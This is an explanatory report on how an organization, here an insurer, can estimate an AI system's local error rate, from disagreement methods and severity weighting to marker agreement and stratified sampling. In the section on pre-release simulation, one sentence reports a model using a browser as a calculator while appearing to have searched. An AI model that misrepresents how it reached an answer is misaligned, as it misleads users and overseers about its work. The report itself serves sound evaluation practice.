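If two systems give contradictory answers, at least one is wrong. One method therefore trains the same classifier twice with different random settings and uses the rate at which the two versions disagree as an estimate of the error rate. In Garg and colleagues' tests, its estimates were off by about 5 to 24 percentage points on the collections where ATC's were off by 0.8 to 7.1.

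Disagreement cannot reveal the errors that both systems share. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how common these are:

share of cases both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the systems' errors. Suppose the insurer also runs its 2,000 coverage disputes through a second system, every dispute has a yes-or-no answer, and each system gets 300 (15%) wrong.

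| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Systems disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 510 |
| 0.3 | 122 | 357 |
| 1 | 300 | 0 |

The error rate is the same in every row, but the insurer sees only the number of disagreements. Exactly one system is wrong in each disagreement, so 357 disagreements mean the two systems made at least 357 errors between them, an average error rate of at least 8.9%. The insurer would need to know the correlation to work out that the actual rate is 15%.

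Gorbett and colleagues measured such correlations by having 15 language models judge whether claims were true. The average correlation between the errors in their text answers was 0.25. For some pairs, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

Choosing models from different families helped little. When the researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, the correlation between errors was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and a second way of reading the verdicts gave a small difference in the opposite direction. The models' individual error rates also matter, and a more different model may be less accurate.

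Shared errors may become a bigger problem as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on HELM, a public collection of tests. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more accurate models did so more often.

An organization can catch some shared errors by asking each question in two opposite forms. The insurer could ask whether a policy covers a loss and, separately, whether the policy excludes it. If a system answers yes to both, the insurer can tell that it has made a mistake without knowing the right answer. But the check misses the error if the system wrongly answers yes to the first question and no to the second, because those answers are consistent. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of text answers, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, after a correction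 for the models' tendency to answer yes.

### Why every method needs an assumption

Suppose 400 of the insurer's coverage disputes depend on whether rain driven in by a storm counts as a flood, and the system always answers that it does. The claims staff follow a rule on this, but it isn't in any document the system can read.

If the staff's rule matches the system's answers, all 400 are right and the month's total is the usual 1,140 errors, or 5.7%. If the rule is the opposite, all 400 are wrong and the total is 1,540, or 7.7%. The questions, the answers, the system's confidence, the second system's answers and the vendor's marked cases are identical either way. A method that uses only these data therefore gives the same estimate in both cases, and in at least one of them it is wrong by at least one percentage point. Marking a few of the 400 answers would show which rule the staff use, but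 collecting more unlabelled questions would not.

Garg and colleagues prove the general result that outside labels and local inputs determine local accuracy only when an assumption also fixes how the right answers depend on the local inputs. They also show that two common assumptions can give different error rates from the same data, so no single method can be correct under both. Importance weighting by input assumes that, for any given input, the probability of each answer being right is the same locally as in the outside data. The sepsis calculation instead assumed that patients with sepsis looked the same at every hospital, as did patients without it, and that only the proportions of the two groups changed.

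Some estimates may still be good, since real shifts may be milder than the storm example. But Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, point out that anyone who relies on a method because it worked in past experiments is assuming that the next shift will resemble the earlier ones. In their tests, three earlier estimators were accurate on average, but when they were wrong they usually overestimated accuracy, and their errors grew as true accuracy fell. An organization would therefore get the most misleading estimates when its system was performing worst.

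### An upper limit from disagreement

Rosenfeld and Garg's own method gives an upper limit on the error rate instead of a best guess. It searches for a "critic", a simple alternative classifier that agrees with the original on outside cases and disagrees with it as much as possible on local ones. It then treats the critic as if it were right:

local error rate ≤ outside error rate + (local disagreement − outside disagreement) + sampling allowance

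Suppose the outside error rate is 2.4% and the critic disagrees with the system on 3% of outside cases and 12% of local ones. The limit on the local error rate is 2.4 + 12 − 3 = 11.4%, plus an allowance for random error. With n outside cases, m local cases and a 5% risk that the limit fails by chance, the allowance is √((n + 4m) × ln 20 / (2nm)). For 1,000 outside and 20,000 local cases, the allowance of 7.8 points raises the limit to 19.2%. With 10,000 outside cases instead, the limit would be 14.0%.

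The method assumes that the true answers do not produce a larger increase in disagreement than the critic does. Apart from random error, this is equivalent to assuming that the limit holds. But the assumption is explicit, and it held in nearly every test on image classifiers, including some whose accuracy had dropped by 70 points. The insurer would find the method hard to use because building a critic requires the model's internal features or its scores for every possible label. A customer renting a language model that writes free text usually has neither.

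### Predicting one benchmark score from others

An organization could also try to predict its error rate from the model's scores on public tests. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model explained most of the variation. Their tool, BenchPress, predicts a missing score from the model's general strength, the benchmark's general difficulty and a two-factor adjustment for what each model is good at.

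The median error on hidden scores was 4.6 points. On 35 of 49 benchmarks, the median error was below 15% of the score itself, so a prediction for a model that scored 80 could be off by almost 12 points and still be within that limit. The tool's 90% prediction intervals were about 27 points wide.

BenchPress is harder to apply to a private workload. To predict a model's score on a benchmark, it needs other models' scores on that benchmark, and it does better when the collection includes another benchmark with closely correlated scores. Nobody has published scores on the insurer's questions, so the insurer would have to run several models on its cases and mark their answers, which is more work than marking the answers of the one system it wants to use. The insurer's error rate also depends on its instructions and document search, while the scores measure only the models.

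*Certifiable Evaluation* proves that if a small number of abilities determine all scores, a benchmark with fewer tasks than abilities cannot give a useful guarantee about unseen tasks. Other methods estimate a model's score on a full benchmark from a few of its questions. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* tested 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks and found that they did much worse on models stronger than those used to build them.

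### A small local audit compared with outside labels

Local labels are not always better than outside ones. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, studied classifiers that return several possible labels when unsure. For every class, the list was meant to contain the right label at least 90% of the time. They compared thresholds for including a label that were set from outside labels with thresholds set from a sample of labelled local cases.

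In one test, a classifier had to recognize 60 kinds of human action performed by people it had not seen before. With outside labels, its lists of possible labels contained the right one 79.3% of the time on average for the six worst actions. Using an audit of 19 local cases per action instead lowered this to 75.7% and made the lists longer. The audit needed about 42 cases per action, or roughly 2,500 in all, to do better than the outside labels.

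But when the researchers moved the classifier to a different dataset recorded with other sensors, the thresholds set from outside labels produced lists that contained the right label only about half the time overall, and almost never for the action with the worst results. The thresholds gave no way to tell in advance which changes in the data would make them fail.

The insurer needs one error rate, not 60 thresholds, so a small audit is more useful to it. A random sample of 100 answers usually gives an estimate within about 4 percentage points of the true rate, which is about half the typical error of the best ATC version on language models. This margin comes from random sampling, so it does not depend on how the insurer's questions compare with the vendor's.

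### Deciding which answers to check first

Label-free methods are more useful for finding answers that are likely to be wrong. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) used a second model to measure how improbable each answer's wording was. On MMLU, this measure rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the first model's own entropy and 50% for chance. A second model can help detect errors that the first made confidently. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and on a test of trivia questions the first model's own confidence sometimes worked better.

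This kind of ranking can also get worse on unfamiliar data. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims that two models had both accepted. It ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time on familiar datasets, but only 64% to 66% on new ones.

Comparing groups of answers may be easier than judging single answers, because averaging removes much of the noise. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro sorted real conversations into 11 categories and tried to predict the average score a model grader would give each category. The predictions followed the grader's scores closely for only four of the nine language models, so an organization would have to check the method on its own model first.

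If the method passed that check, the insurer could use it each week to compare its four kinds of question and send the most suspicious answers to staff. Those selected answers, like the ones customers complain about, would give too high an error rate for the whole workload.

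## Deciding what counts as an error

Before anyone can label the AI system's answers right or wrong, the insurer has to decide what to judge and what counts as an error. These choices can change the measured error rate as much as buying a different system would, even though the answers stay the same.

### Answers, conversations or customers

The unit of counting is whatever gets a single verdict, such as an answer, a conversation, a document or a customer. Suppose the insurer's 20,000 questions arrive in 5,000 conversations of four questions each. The system gets 5.7% of answers wrong. If the errors are independent, about 21% of conversations contain at least one. If every wrong answer is in a different conversation, the figure is 22.8%, and if every conversation with an error has all four answers wrong, it is 5.7%. The insurer therefore can't work out the rate for conversations from the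 rate for answers alone, and has to record which answers belong to the same conversation.

The choice made a large difference in another study of the Epic Sepsis Model. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. They set the alert threshold at a score of 25 and counted the results in two ways.

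| | Counted by hospital stay | Counted by prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | about 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

To count by stay, the researchers gave each stay one score. For patients who developed sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. To count by prediction, they took the highest score of the previous two hours each hour and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight.

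A patient might set off false alerts for three days and then develop sepsis. If errors are counted by stay, that patient is a success as long as the score was also high in the last eight hours before sepsis began, and the earlier false alerts are not counted. Patients without sepsis also had few chances to set off a false alert, because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues argue that counting by stay therefore makes the model look better than it is. It also requires knowing when sepsis began, and a nurse looking at an alert doesn't know that.

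Counting by prediction involves choices, such as how many hours ahead to look. Many hospitals mute alerts for a while after each one. When the researchers simulated eight hours of muting, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. The two counts differed less at the four health systems described earlier, where the AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 by stay and 0.75 to 0.85 by prediction with a 12-hour window.

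A nurse has to respond to each alert, so the count by prediction is a better guide to workload. A hospital that wants to know how many sepsis patients get at least one warning needs the count by stay. For the insurer, counting by answer suits decisions about what staff must check, but a customer may act on a whole conversation.

Error rates can be very high when each unit has many parts that must all be right. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, reports results on GDP.pdf, a benchmark of questions about long professional documents. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria for the benchmark, and a response passes a task only if it meets every criterion for that task. The best model in September 2026 passed 33.2% of tasks. A system that met each of ten criteria 90% of the time would meet all ten on only about 35% of tasks, if its failures were unrelated, so failing two-thirds of the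 tasks doesn't mean the model got two-thirds of the details wrong.

Improvement can also look large in one unit and small in another. On one set of problems in *PHYRD* (2026), a physics research benchmark, a GPT model got 21 parts wrong without software tools and 12 with them, but it completely solved only two more problems with the tools.

### When the system doesn't answer

A system that answers more questions has more chances to be wrong. On the same *PHYRD* problems, the language model GLM made 70 errors with tools and 61 without, because it gave final answers more often when it had tools. An organization therefore has to decide how to count a refusal or an "I don't know".

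Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, keeps wrong answers apart from missing ones. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it fails to give a right answer:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports October 2026 results in which Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of questions right and had a hallucination rate of 11%. This means it gave wrong answers to 11% of the other 42%, or about 5% of all questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a hallucination rate of 50% and a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 48, so it must have got about 65% right and 17% wrong.

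| Share of all questions (rounded) | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 58% | 65% |
| Wrong | 5% | 17% |
| Partly right or not attempted | 37% | 17% |
| Error rate if only wrong answers count | 5% | 17% |
| Error rate if anything but a right answer counts | 42% | 35% |

A buyer can choose between Gemini and Opus by judging how much damage a missing or partly right answer does in its own work compared with a wrong one. The two systems tie when it does just under two-thirds as much. Opus is better if it does more damage than that, and Gemini is better if it does less, especially if it does none.

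A hallucination rate is easy to mistake for an error rate. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a 59% hallucination rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, yet only one model, Claude Fable 5.2, got more questions right. If a model with that rate got 65% of questions right, it would answer 59% of the remaining 35% wrongly, or about 21% of all questions.

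The insurer's system currently answers everything, so its 1,140 errors are all wrong answers. Suppose the vendor offers a cautious setting that passes 1,600 questions a month to staff, including 600 that the system would have got wrong. That would leave 540 wrong answers. The error rate would be 2.7% of all questions, 2.9% of the questions the system answered, or 10.7% of all questions if every handover counts as an error. A vendor could correctly quote any of the three. The insurer learns more from two separate figures, 540 wrong answers and 1,600 handovers, because wrong answers harm customers while handovers take up staff time.

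Some questions should go unanswered. If a customer asks for details of a neighbour's policy, a refusal is correct and even an accurate answer is an error. The insurer has to list such questions in advance, or its markers will mark them inconsistently.

### How much harm an error does

A plain error rate gives a needless request for a document the same weight as a promise to pay a claim that the policy excludes. A severity scale sorts errors by the harm they do, and a cost-weighted error rate then counts each one by its cost:

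cost-weighted error rate = sum over severity levels of (share of outputs with an error at that level) × (cost of such an error)

The rival to the insurer's system gets 1,430 questions a month wrong, and most of those errors could be requests for documents that the insurer doesn't need.

| Severity | Example | Cost | Current system | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Asks for a document the insurer doesn't need | 1 | 900 | 1,300 |
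| Moderate | Gives the wrong excess, so staff must correct the claim | 10 | 200 | 120 |
| Severe | Promises to pay for a loss the policy excludes | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| All errors | | | 1,140 | 1,430 |
| Total cost | | | 6,900 | 3,500 |

The rival has a higher plain error rate (7.15% compared with 5.7%), but its cost-weighted rate is about half as high (0.175 per question compared with 0.345).

This result depends on the costs. With costs of 1, 2 and 5, the current system has a slightly lower total than its rival, 1,500 against 1,590. The insurer can base the costs on its own records of staff time, compensation and complaints. It should set them before seeing either system's results, so that nobody can choose costs that favour the system they prefer.

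Artificial Analysis uses a blunter rule in its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey. A piece of work that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. This rule suits work where one invented fact makes the whole document unusable.

The plain rate is still useful alongside the weighted one. The insurer can use it to work out how many answers need correcting. The weighted rate is also harder to estimate, because more than half of the current system's total cost comes from 40 answers in 20,000, and a small sample may contain none of them.

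### Writing the marking guide

A marking guide records these decisions so that different people apply the same standard. There is no standard way to write one. OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, says that there are not yet definitive processes for evaluations built around one organization's workflow.

Some benchmarks have marking instructions that an organization could copy. The instructions for *PRL-Bench* (2026), another physics benchmark, require a verdict on every subtask, exactly one error type from a fixed list and a reason of one to three sentences. The list separates wrong concepts or formulas, invalid derivation steps, calculation mistakes and incomplete answers.

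Classifying errors by type helps an organization decide how to address them. On the *PHYRD* problems that required models to reproduce published results, 20 of the GPT model's 31 incorrect answers had incomplete derivations or conclusions, while 29 of GLM's 47 contained calculation mistakes. Giving the models a calculator might fix many of GLM's errors but few of GPT's.

The insurer's guide would specify the unit, the questions the system should refuse, the severity levels and which document decides a dispute. It would also include any rule that staff apply from memory, such as whether storm-driven rain counts as a flood. Borderline examples with verdicts are probably the most useful part. A marker can interpret "the answer must be complete" in many ways, but an example of an answer marked wrong for omitting the claims deadline leaves less room for doubt.

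However carefully the insurer writes the guide, its markers will probably want to change it once they start reading answers. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this criteria drift, and found that people refined their criteria in response to the outputs they were grading. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found the same thing even among people who had already set criteria from their own field. After seeing outputs, they were more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability.

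The new criteria may be better, because a marker who has never seen the system omit a deadline may not think to count the omission as an error. But the criteria may also fit the quirks of the outputs that came first, a concern that *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* raises about its own results. If the insurer refines its guide on one system's answers and then uses it to compare two systems, the guide will cover the first system's faults in more detail than the second's.

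If the markers' standard shifts partway through a test, the overall error rate is hard to interpret. Suppose markers find 14 errors in the first 250 answers, then start counting omitted deadlines as errors and find 24 in the next 250. The combined rate of 7.6% fits neither standard. The insurer can avoid this by trying out a draft marking guide on a separate batch of answers from every system it is comparing, and settling the wording before the real test. If the guide changes later, someone must re-mark the earlier answers. A new model may make new kinds of mistake, so the insurer should review the guide whenever the vendor replaces the model.

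### How far two markers agree

Even with a good guide, people disagree. To find out how much, two markers label the same answers, say 200 of the insurer's, without seeing each other's verdicts.

| | Marker B: right | Marker B: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Marker A: right | 182 | 6 |
| Marker A: wrong | 6 | 6 |

They agree on 188 answers, or 94%. This sounds good, but most answers are right, so even careless markers would agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, removes the agreement that chance would produce:

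κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each marker calls 6% of answers wrong. If they did so at random, both would call 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36% of answers wrong and 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% right, so they would agree on 88.72% by chance. They actually agree on 94%, which gives a kappa of (0.94 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The markers therefore achieved less than half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

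Kappa depends on how common errors are. If each marker had called half the answers wrong, the same 94% agreement would give a kappa of 0.88, so the insurer should look at the table as well. It shows that two people can report the same error rate while disagreeing about most of the errors. Both markers called 6% of the answers wrong, but they agreed on only six of the 18 answers that at least one of them called wrong.

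A third person, ideally one with authority over the relevant policy, can settle the 12 disagreements and record the reason for each. If the same kind of case keeps coming up, the guide needs a new rule. The insurer should also keep the original labels, because agreement measured after a discussion doesn't show how reliable a single marker is.

In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of a programming benchmark called SWE-Bench Pro, five trained engineers reviewed each suspect task. They formed their own judgment before looking at an automated analysis, which matters because a reviewer who has already seen a verdict is likely to lean towards it. They also rated the severity of any fault and escalated disagreements and doubtful cases.

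Markers may also be biased towards a system they like or against one they distrust. The insurer should remove names and logos, put the systems' answers in random order and, if it can, mix in answers written by staff. Artificial Analysis similarly uses blind votes to compare 3D scenes built by different models. Hiding the source works less well on text if one system has a recognizable style.

None of this catches a mistake that the markers share, such as misreading the same exclusion.

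### When the reference answer is wrong

Markers often compare each output with a reference answer that an expert has prepared. If the reference is wrong, a correct output counts as an error.

Benchmark developers have made this mistake on a large scale. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems, and a model's solution to each must pass automated tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a review of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they found. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

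In 35.5%, the tests required details that were not in the problem description. One test required a function called "get_annotation", so a working solution that gave the function another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not include. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, which are the most likely to be faulty. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. Three experts had already reviewed every problem in 2024 to remove such faults, so even careful review by several people can leave many behind.

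Faulty tests can also make a system look better than it is. In SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI found tests that covered too little of the requested feature, so incomplete solutions could pass. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken in some way and withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

Experts in other fields also write wrong reference answers. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with a solution from a specialist. The researchers first thought that GPT-6 Astra had failed several, but when the specialists looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. Each time they corrected a solution, Astra's answer turned out to be right. Its final score was 49 out of 50. The researchers also found two problems that didn't fully specify which conventions to use, and widened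 the marking key to accept the agents' choices.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists sort apparent errors on six benchmarks into model errors, grader errors (a right answer marked wrong against a sound reference) and benchmark errors (a faulty question or reference). On three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the physicists checked 152 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to have failed on every attempt and found only four model errors. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after this review. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the physicists kept only 116 of the 202 questions and those they dropped may have been harder. An insurer can use the same three categories when it reviews its first batch of errors.

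As AI systems improve, more of their apparent errors are likely to be mistakes in the marking. Suppose the insurer's markers get 3% of labels wrong, and are equally likely to mislabel a right answer and a wrong one:

measured error rate = true rate × (1 − 0.03) + (1 − true rate) × 0.03

With a true rate of 5.7%, the measured rate is 8.4%. Markers pass about 34 of the 1,140 wrong answers and mark about 566 of the 18,860 right answers as wrong. The insurer would count 1,672 errors, about a third of which would be right answers. If the true rate fell to 1%, the measured rate would be 3.9%, almost four times the true rate.

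The measured error rate depends on the direction of the labeling mistakes as well as their number. It would be 8.7% if all 600 wrong labels were right answers marked wrong, and 2.7% if they were all wrong answers marked right.

Rechecking the answers marked wrong takes little work and can correct some of the markers' mistakes. In a random sample of 2,000, markers who are equally likely to err in either direction would mark about 167 answers wrong. Rechecking those 167 accurately would remove about 57 false errors and lower the estimated error rate to 5.5%. But this check can only lower the estimate. If the markers are lenient, or the reference answers contain the same mistakes as the system's, the missed errors are among the 1,833 answers that passed, so the insurer should recheck a random selection of those too.

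## Choosing which local cases to test

The insurer can afford 400 human labels a month for its 20,000 answers. To pick 400 at random, it needs a list of all 20,000, with one entry for each unit it has decided to count. Survey statisticians call this list a sampling frame. A case that isn't on the list can't be selected, so even a random sample describes only the cases on it.

### What the list leaves out

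The obvious list to sample from is the system's log, which may be incomplete. Suppose the log records a question only if the conversation ends normally, and 1,000 questions a month come from customers who give up halfway. If the system got 240 of those wrong, the log contains 19,000 questions and 900 errors, and large samples from it will give an error rate near 4.7% instead of 5.7%. The insurer can discover the gap by comparing the log with a separate count, such as the number of questions its website received. But it still won't know how many of the 1,000 missing questions the system got wrong, so it can only conclude that the error rate is between 4.5% and 9.5%.

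Records from before launch have a different weakness, because a new system can change what people ask. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) analysed 138,000 donated ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. The share in which the user followed at least one of the model's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%. An insurer's old letters and emails contain no questions prompted by a model's suggestions.

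A system's users can also change. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied six months of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%, while more complex research rose from 12.7% to 19.2%. They also followed about 12,000 users, whose habits hardly changed. Most of the shift came from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones, so the first few months of a log may poorly represent how later users behave.

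Suppose the insurer's chatbot makes asking so easy that routine questions rise from 12,000 to 22,000 a month and nothing else changes. The system then makes 1,340 errors in 30,000 answers. Its error rate falls to 4.5%, although customers receive 200 more wrong answers a month. The insurer can correct an old estimate for this change by reweighting it to match the new mix of questions, as with the vendor's benchmark.

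### Questions written by a language model

A language model can read an organization's documents and cheaply write thousands of test questions about them. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compared 1,851 such questions for a chatbot at a university faculty in Warsaw with 322 real ones from students. The synthetic questions averaged 15.7 words, compared with 6.8 for the students' questions. Class schedules accounted for 27% of the students' questions but only 8% of the synthetic ones, and the model wrote none about the academic calendar.

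The researchers then measured how often the page with the answer appeared among the chatbot's top five search results. Three versions of the search scored 82% to 90% on the synthetic questions and 53% to 55% on the students' questions. Always returning the five most requested pages would have scored 54.5% on the students' questions. The version that did best on the synthetic questions took eight times as long as the fastest and did no better on the students' questions.

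This comparison covered only 165 of the students' questions. No single page answered the other 157, often because they needed live or personal information. Every synthetic question came from a page, so the synthetic set could not test whether the chatbot recognizes a question it should pass to staff.

Synthetic questions can also make a system look worse than it is. In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested the search behind the Danish National Encyclopedia's question-answering system. Judging by the synthetic queries, over 90% of queries needed help from a language model before the search could find good sources. Only 27.8% of real queries did, because users mostly typed short topic names that matched the words in the articles. An organization therefore can't treat a synthetic test as either a best case or a worst case.

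Simulating whole conversations is also difficult because simulated customers behave differently from real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent, then had 31 language models play the customer. The simulated customers supplied all their information early and rarely objected to mistakes, and the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. But Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated customers overstated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones, so no fixed correction would work. The simulated customers also represented speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English less accurately than other groups.

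Synthetic cases are useful for checking whether a system can handle a situation that hasn't occurred yet, such as a policy that goes on sale next month, but they don't show how often the system will fail in actual use.

### When there are no logs yet

Before launch, the insurer can run the system on questions that customers have already asked its staff. OpenAI does something similar before it releases a model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and counted several kinds of misbehaviour in the replies.

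Their largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was in how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have searched. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the rate in service was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test and live setups, and changes in what users asked mattered less. An insurer that replays old questions should therefore give the system the same instructions and document search it will have in service. It should also supply the policy documents that applied when the customer wrote, or the system may answer correctly under the new terms and be marked wrong.

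An organization without suitable records can ask people what they would want to know. Kucia and Gawlik collected their 322 questions by asking students what they had recently needed answered, and 89 students replied. A survey like this shows how people phrase questions, but its results depend on who replies and what they remember, so it is a less reliable guide than records to how common each type of question is.

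The insurer could get a better list by running the system alongside its current process. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) calls this shadow deployment. Staff would answer every question as usual while the system wrote its own answers, which customers would not see. The insurer would get current questions in their current proportions without any risk to customers.

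*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a trial of a model that predicts homelessness. In September 2022 the model listed 100 people at risk, while officials kept allocating rental assistance through the existing process. Over the next year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services. The results took a year to collect and were still hard to interpret, because 12 people on the list received rental assistance. That may have kept some of them from needing those services, making correct predictions look wrong.

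Customers see only the staff's answers during shadow running, so it also can't show what follow-up questions they would ask the system or whether they would act on a misleading answer from it. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026) recommends replaying past cases first, then running in shadow, then letting the system handle low-risk live tasks with staff as a fallback.

### Limits on using customers' records

Real questions contain personal details. *Bowling with ChatGPT* found that most of its participants had revealed personal data to the chatbot by mid-2025. An insurer's records also describe injuries, bank accounts and other people involved in accidents. Whether the insurer may use these records for testing depends on the law where it operates, what it has told its customers and its contract with the vendor. The insurer needs to settle this before anyone copies records into a test set or sends them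 to an outside model.

Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Software first removed identifying details, and the researchers published only aggregate figures. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest keeps samples and labels in tables with restricted access and limits how long they are stored.

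Such precautions can also bias the estimate. The OpenAI study left out business customers, temporary chats and, for technical reasons, conversations with attachments, so its rates best describe the remaining traffic. An insurer that left out attachments would not test the system on its scanned documents.

Customers who refuse permission may also differ from the rest. Suppose half of the insurer's coverage disputes come from customers who refuse. The list then has 19,000 questions and an error rate of 5.2%. If the insurer can still count every dispute without reading it, it can give disputes their full 10% weight and recover the 5.7% rate. This works only if the disputes it may read are as hard as the ones it may not read.

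Removing personal details can create errors too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports an apparent rise in fabricated facts but says that this removal may have caused some false positives. If software deleted accident dates from the insurer's cases, the system couldn't calculate some claims. Shifting all the dates in a case by the same number of days would hide the real dates but preserve the intervals between them.

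### Stratified sampling step by step

With a simple random sample, chance decides how many cases of each kind the insurer gets. Only 5% of its questions involve scanned or foreign-language documents, so 400 random cases would include about 20 of them, sometimes as few as 12. Stratified sampling fixes the numbers in advance:

1. Divide the list into strata, groups that don't overlap and together include every case. The insurer uses its four kinds of question.
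2. Count the cases in each stratum and work out its share of the workload.
3. Decide how many cases to check in each stratum.
4. Pick that many at random within each stratum.
5. Have people mark them, and work out the error rate in each stratum.
6. Multiply each error rate by the stratum's share of the workload and add the results.

The last step is the same weighted sum as before, with W for a stratum's share of the workload and p for the error rate found in its sample:

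estimated local error rate = sum over strata of W × p

The insurer has to sort the cases into strata before marking them, and will probably use software to do it. Sorting mistakes don't bias the overall estimate, provided the insurer uses the same sorting to count the cases and to draw the sample. But they do affect the results for each stratum. If the software puts some disputes among the routine questions, for example, the "routine" error rate will cover those disputes too.

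The variance measures how much the estimate would vary from one sample to another. With n for the number of cases checked in a stratum:

variance = sum over strata of W² × p(1 − p) / n

Here p is the stratum's true error rate, which the insurer would have to replace with its estimate. The square root of the variance is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate. If a sample includes a large part of a stratum, the insurer can multiply that stratum's term by the fraction it left unchecked. For example, checking 100 of the 1,000 scanned and foreign-language documents would reduce their term by 10%. The calculations below omit this correction because it makes little difference to the total.

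### Four ways to use 400 labels

The true error rates in the insurer's four strata are 2%, 6%, 15% and 30%, so it is possible to calculate how well different designs would work. Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the labels as it has of the workload. Equal allocation gives each stratum 100. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives the smallest possible variance for the overall rate:

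cases in a stratum = 400 × W√(p(1 − p)) / (sum of W√(p(1 − p)) over all strata)

It assigns more labels to strata that are large or whose answers are a less predictable mixture of right and wrong.

| Design | Routine | Claims | Disputes | Scanned or foreign-language | Standard error, whole workload | Standard error, scanned or foreign-language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 240 | about 100 | about 40 | about 20 | 1.16 points | about 10 points |
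| Proportional | 240 | 100 | 40 | 20 | 1.11 points | 10.2 points |
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.11 points | 4.6 points |
| Neyman | 166 | 118 | 71 | 45 | 1.01 points | 6.8 points |

Dividing the workload by topic hardly improves the overall estimate. Proportional allocation removes only about 9% of the total variance, the part caused by drawing too many or too few cases from each topic. The rest comes from not knowing which answers within each topic are wrong. Even Neyman allocation is only as precise as a simple random sample of about 530 cases.

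Strata are more useful for measuring the error rate on each kind of question. With 20 scanned and foreign-language documents, the insurer could easily find an error rate of 20% or 40% when the true rate is 30%, but with 100 it would usually come within 5 points. Equal allocation provides this larger sample while keeping the overall estimate as precise as with proportional allocation. The insurer could then decide to send scanned documents to staff and let the system answer routine questions.

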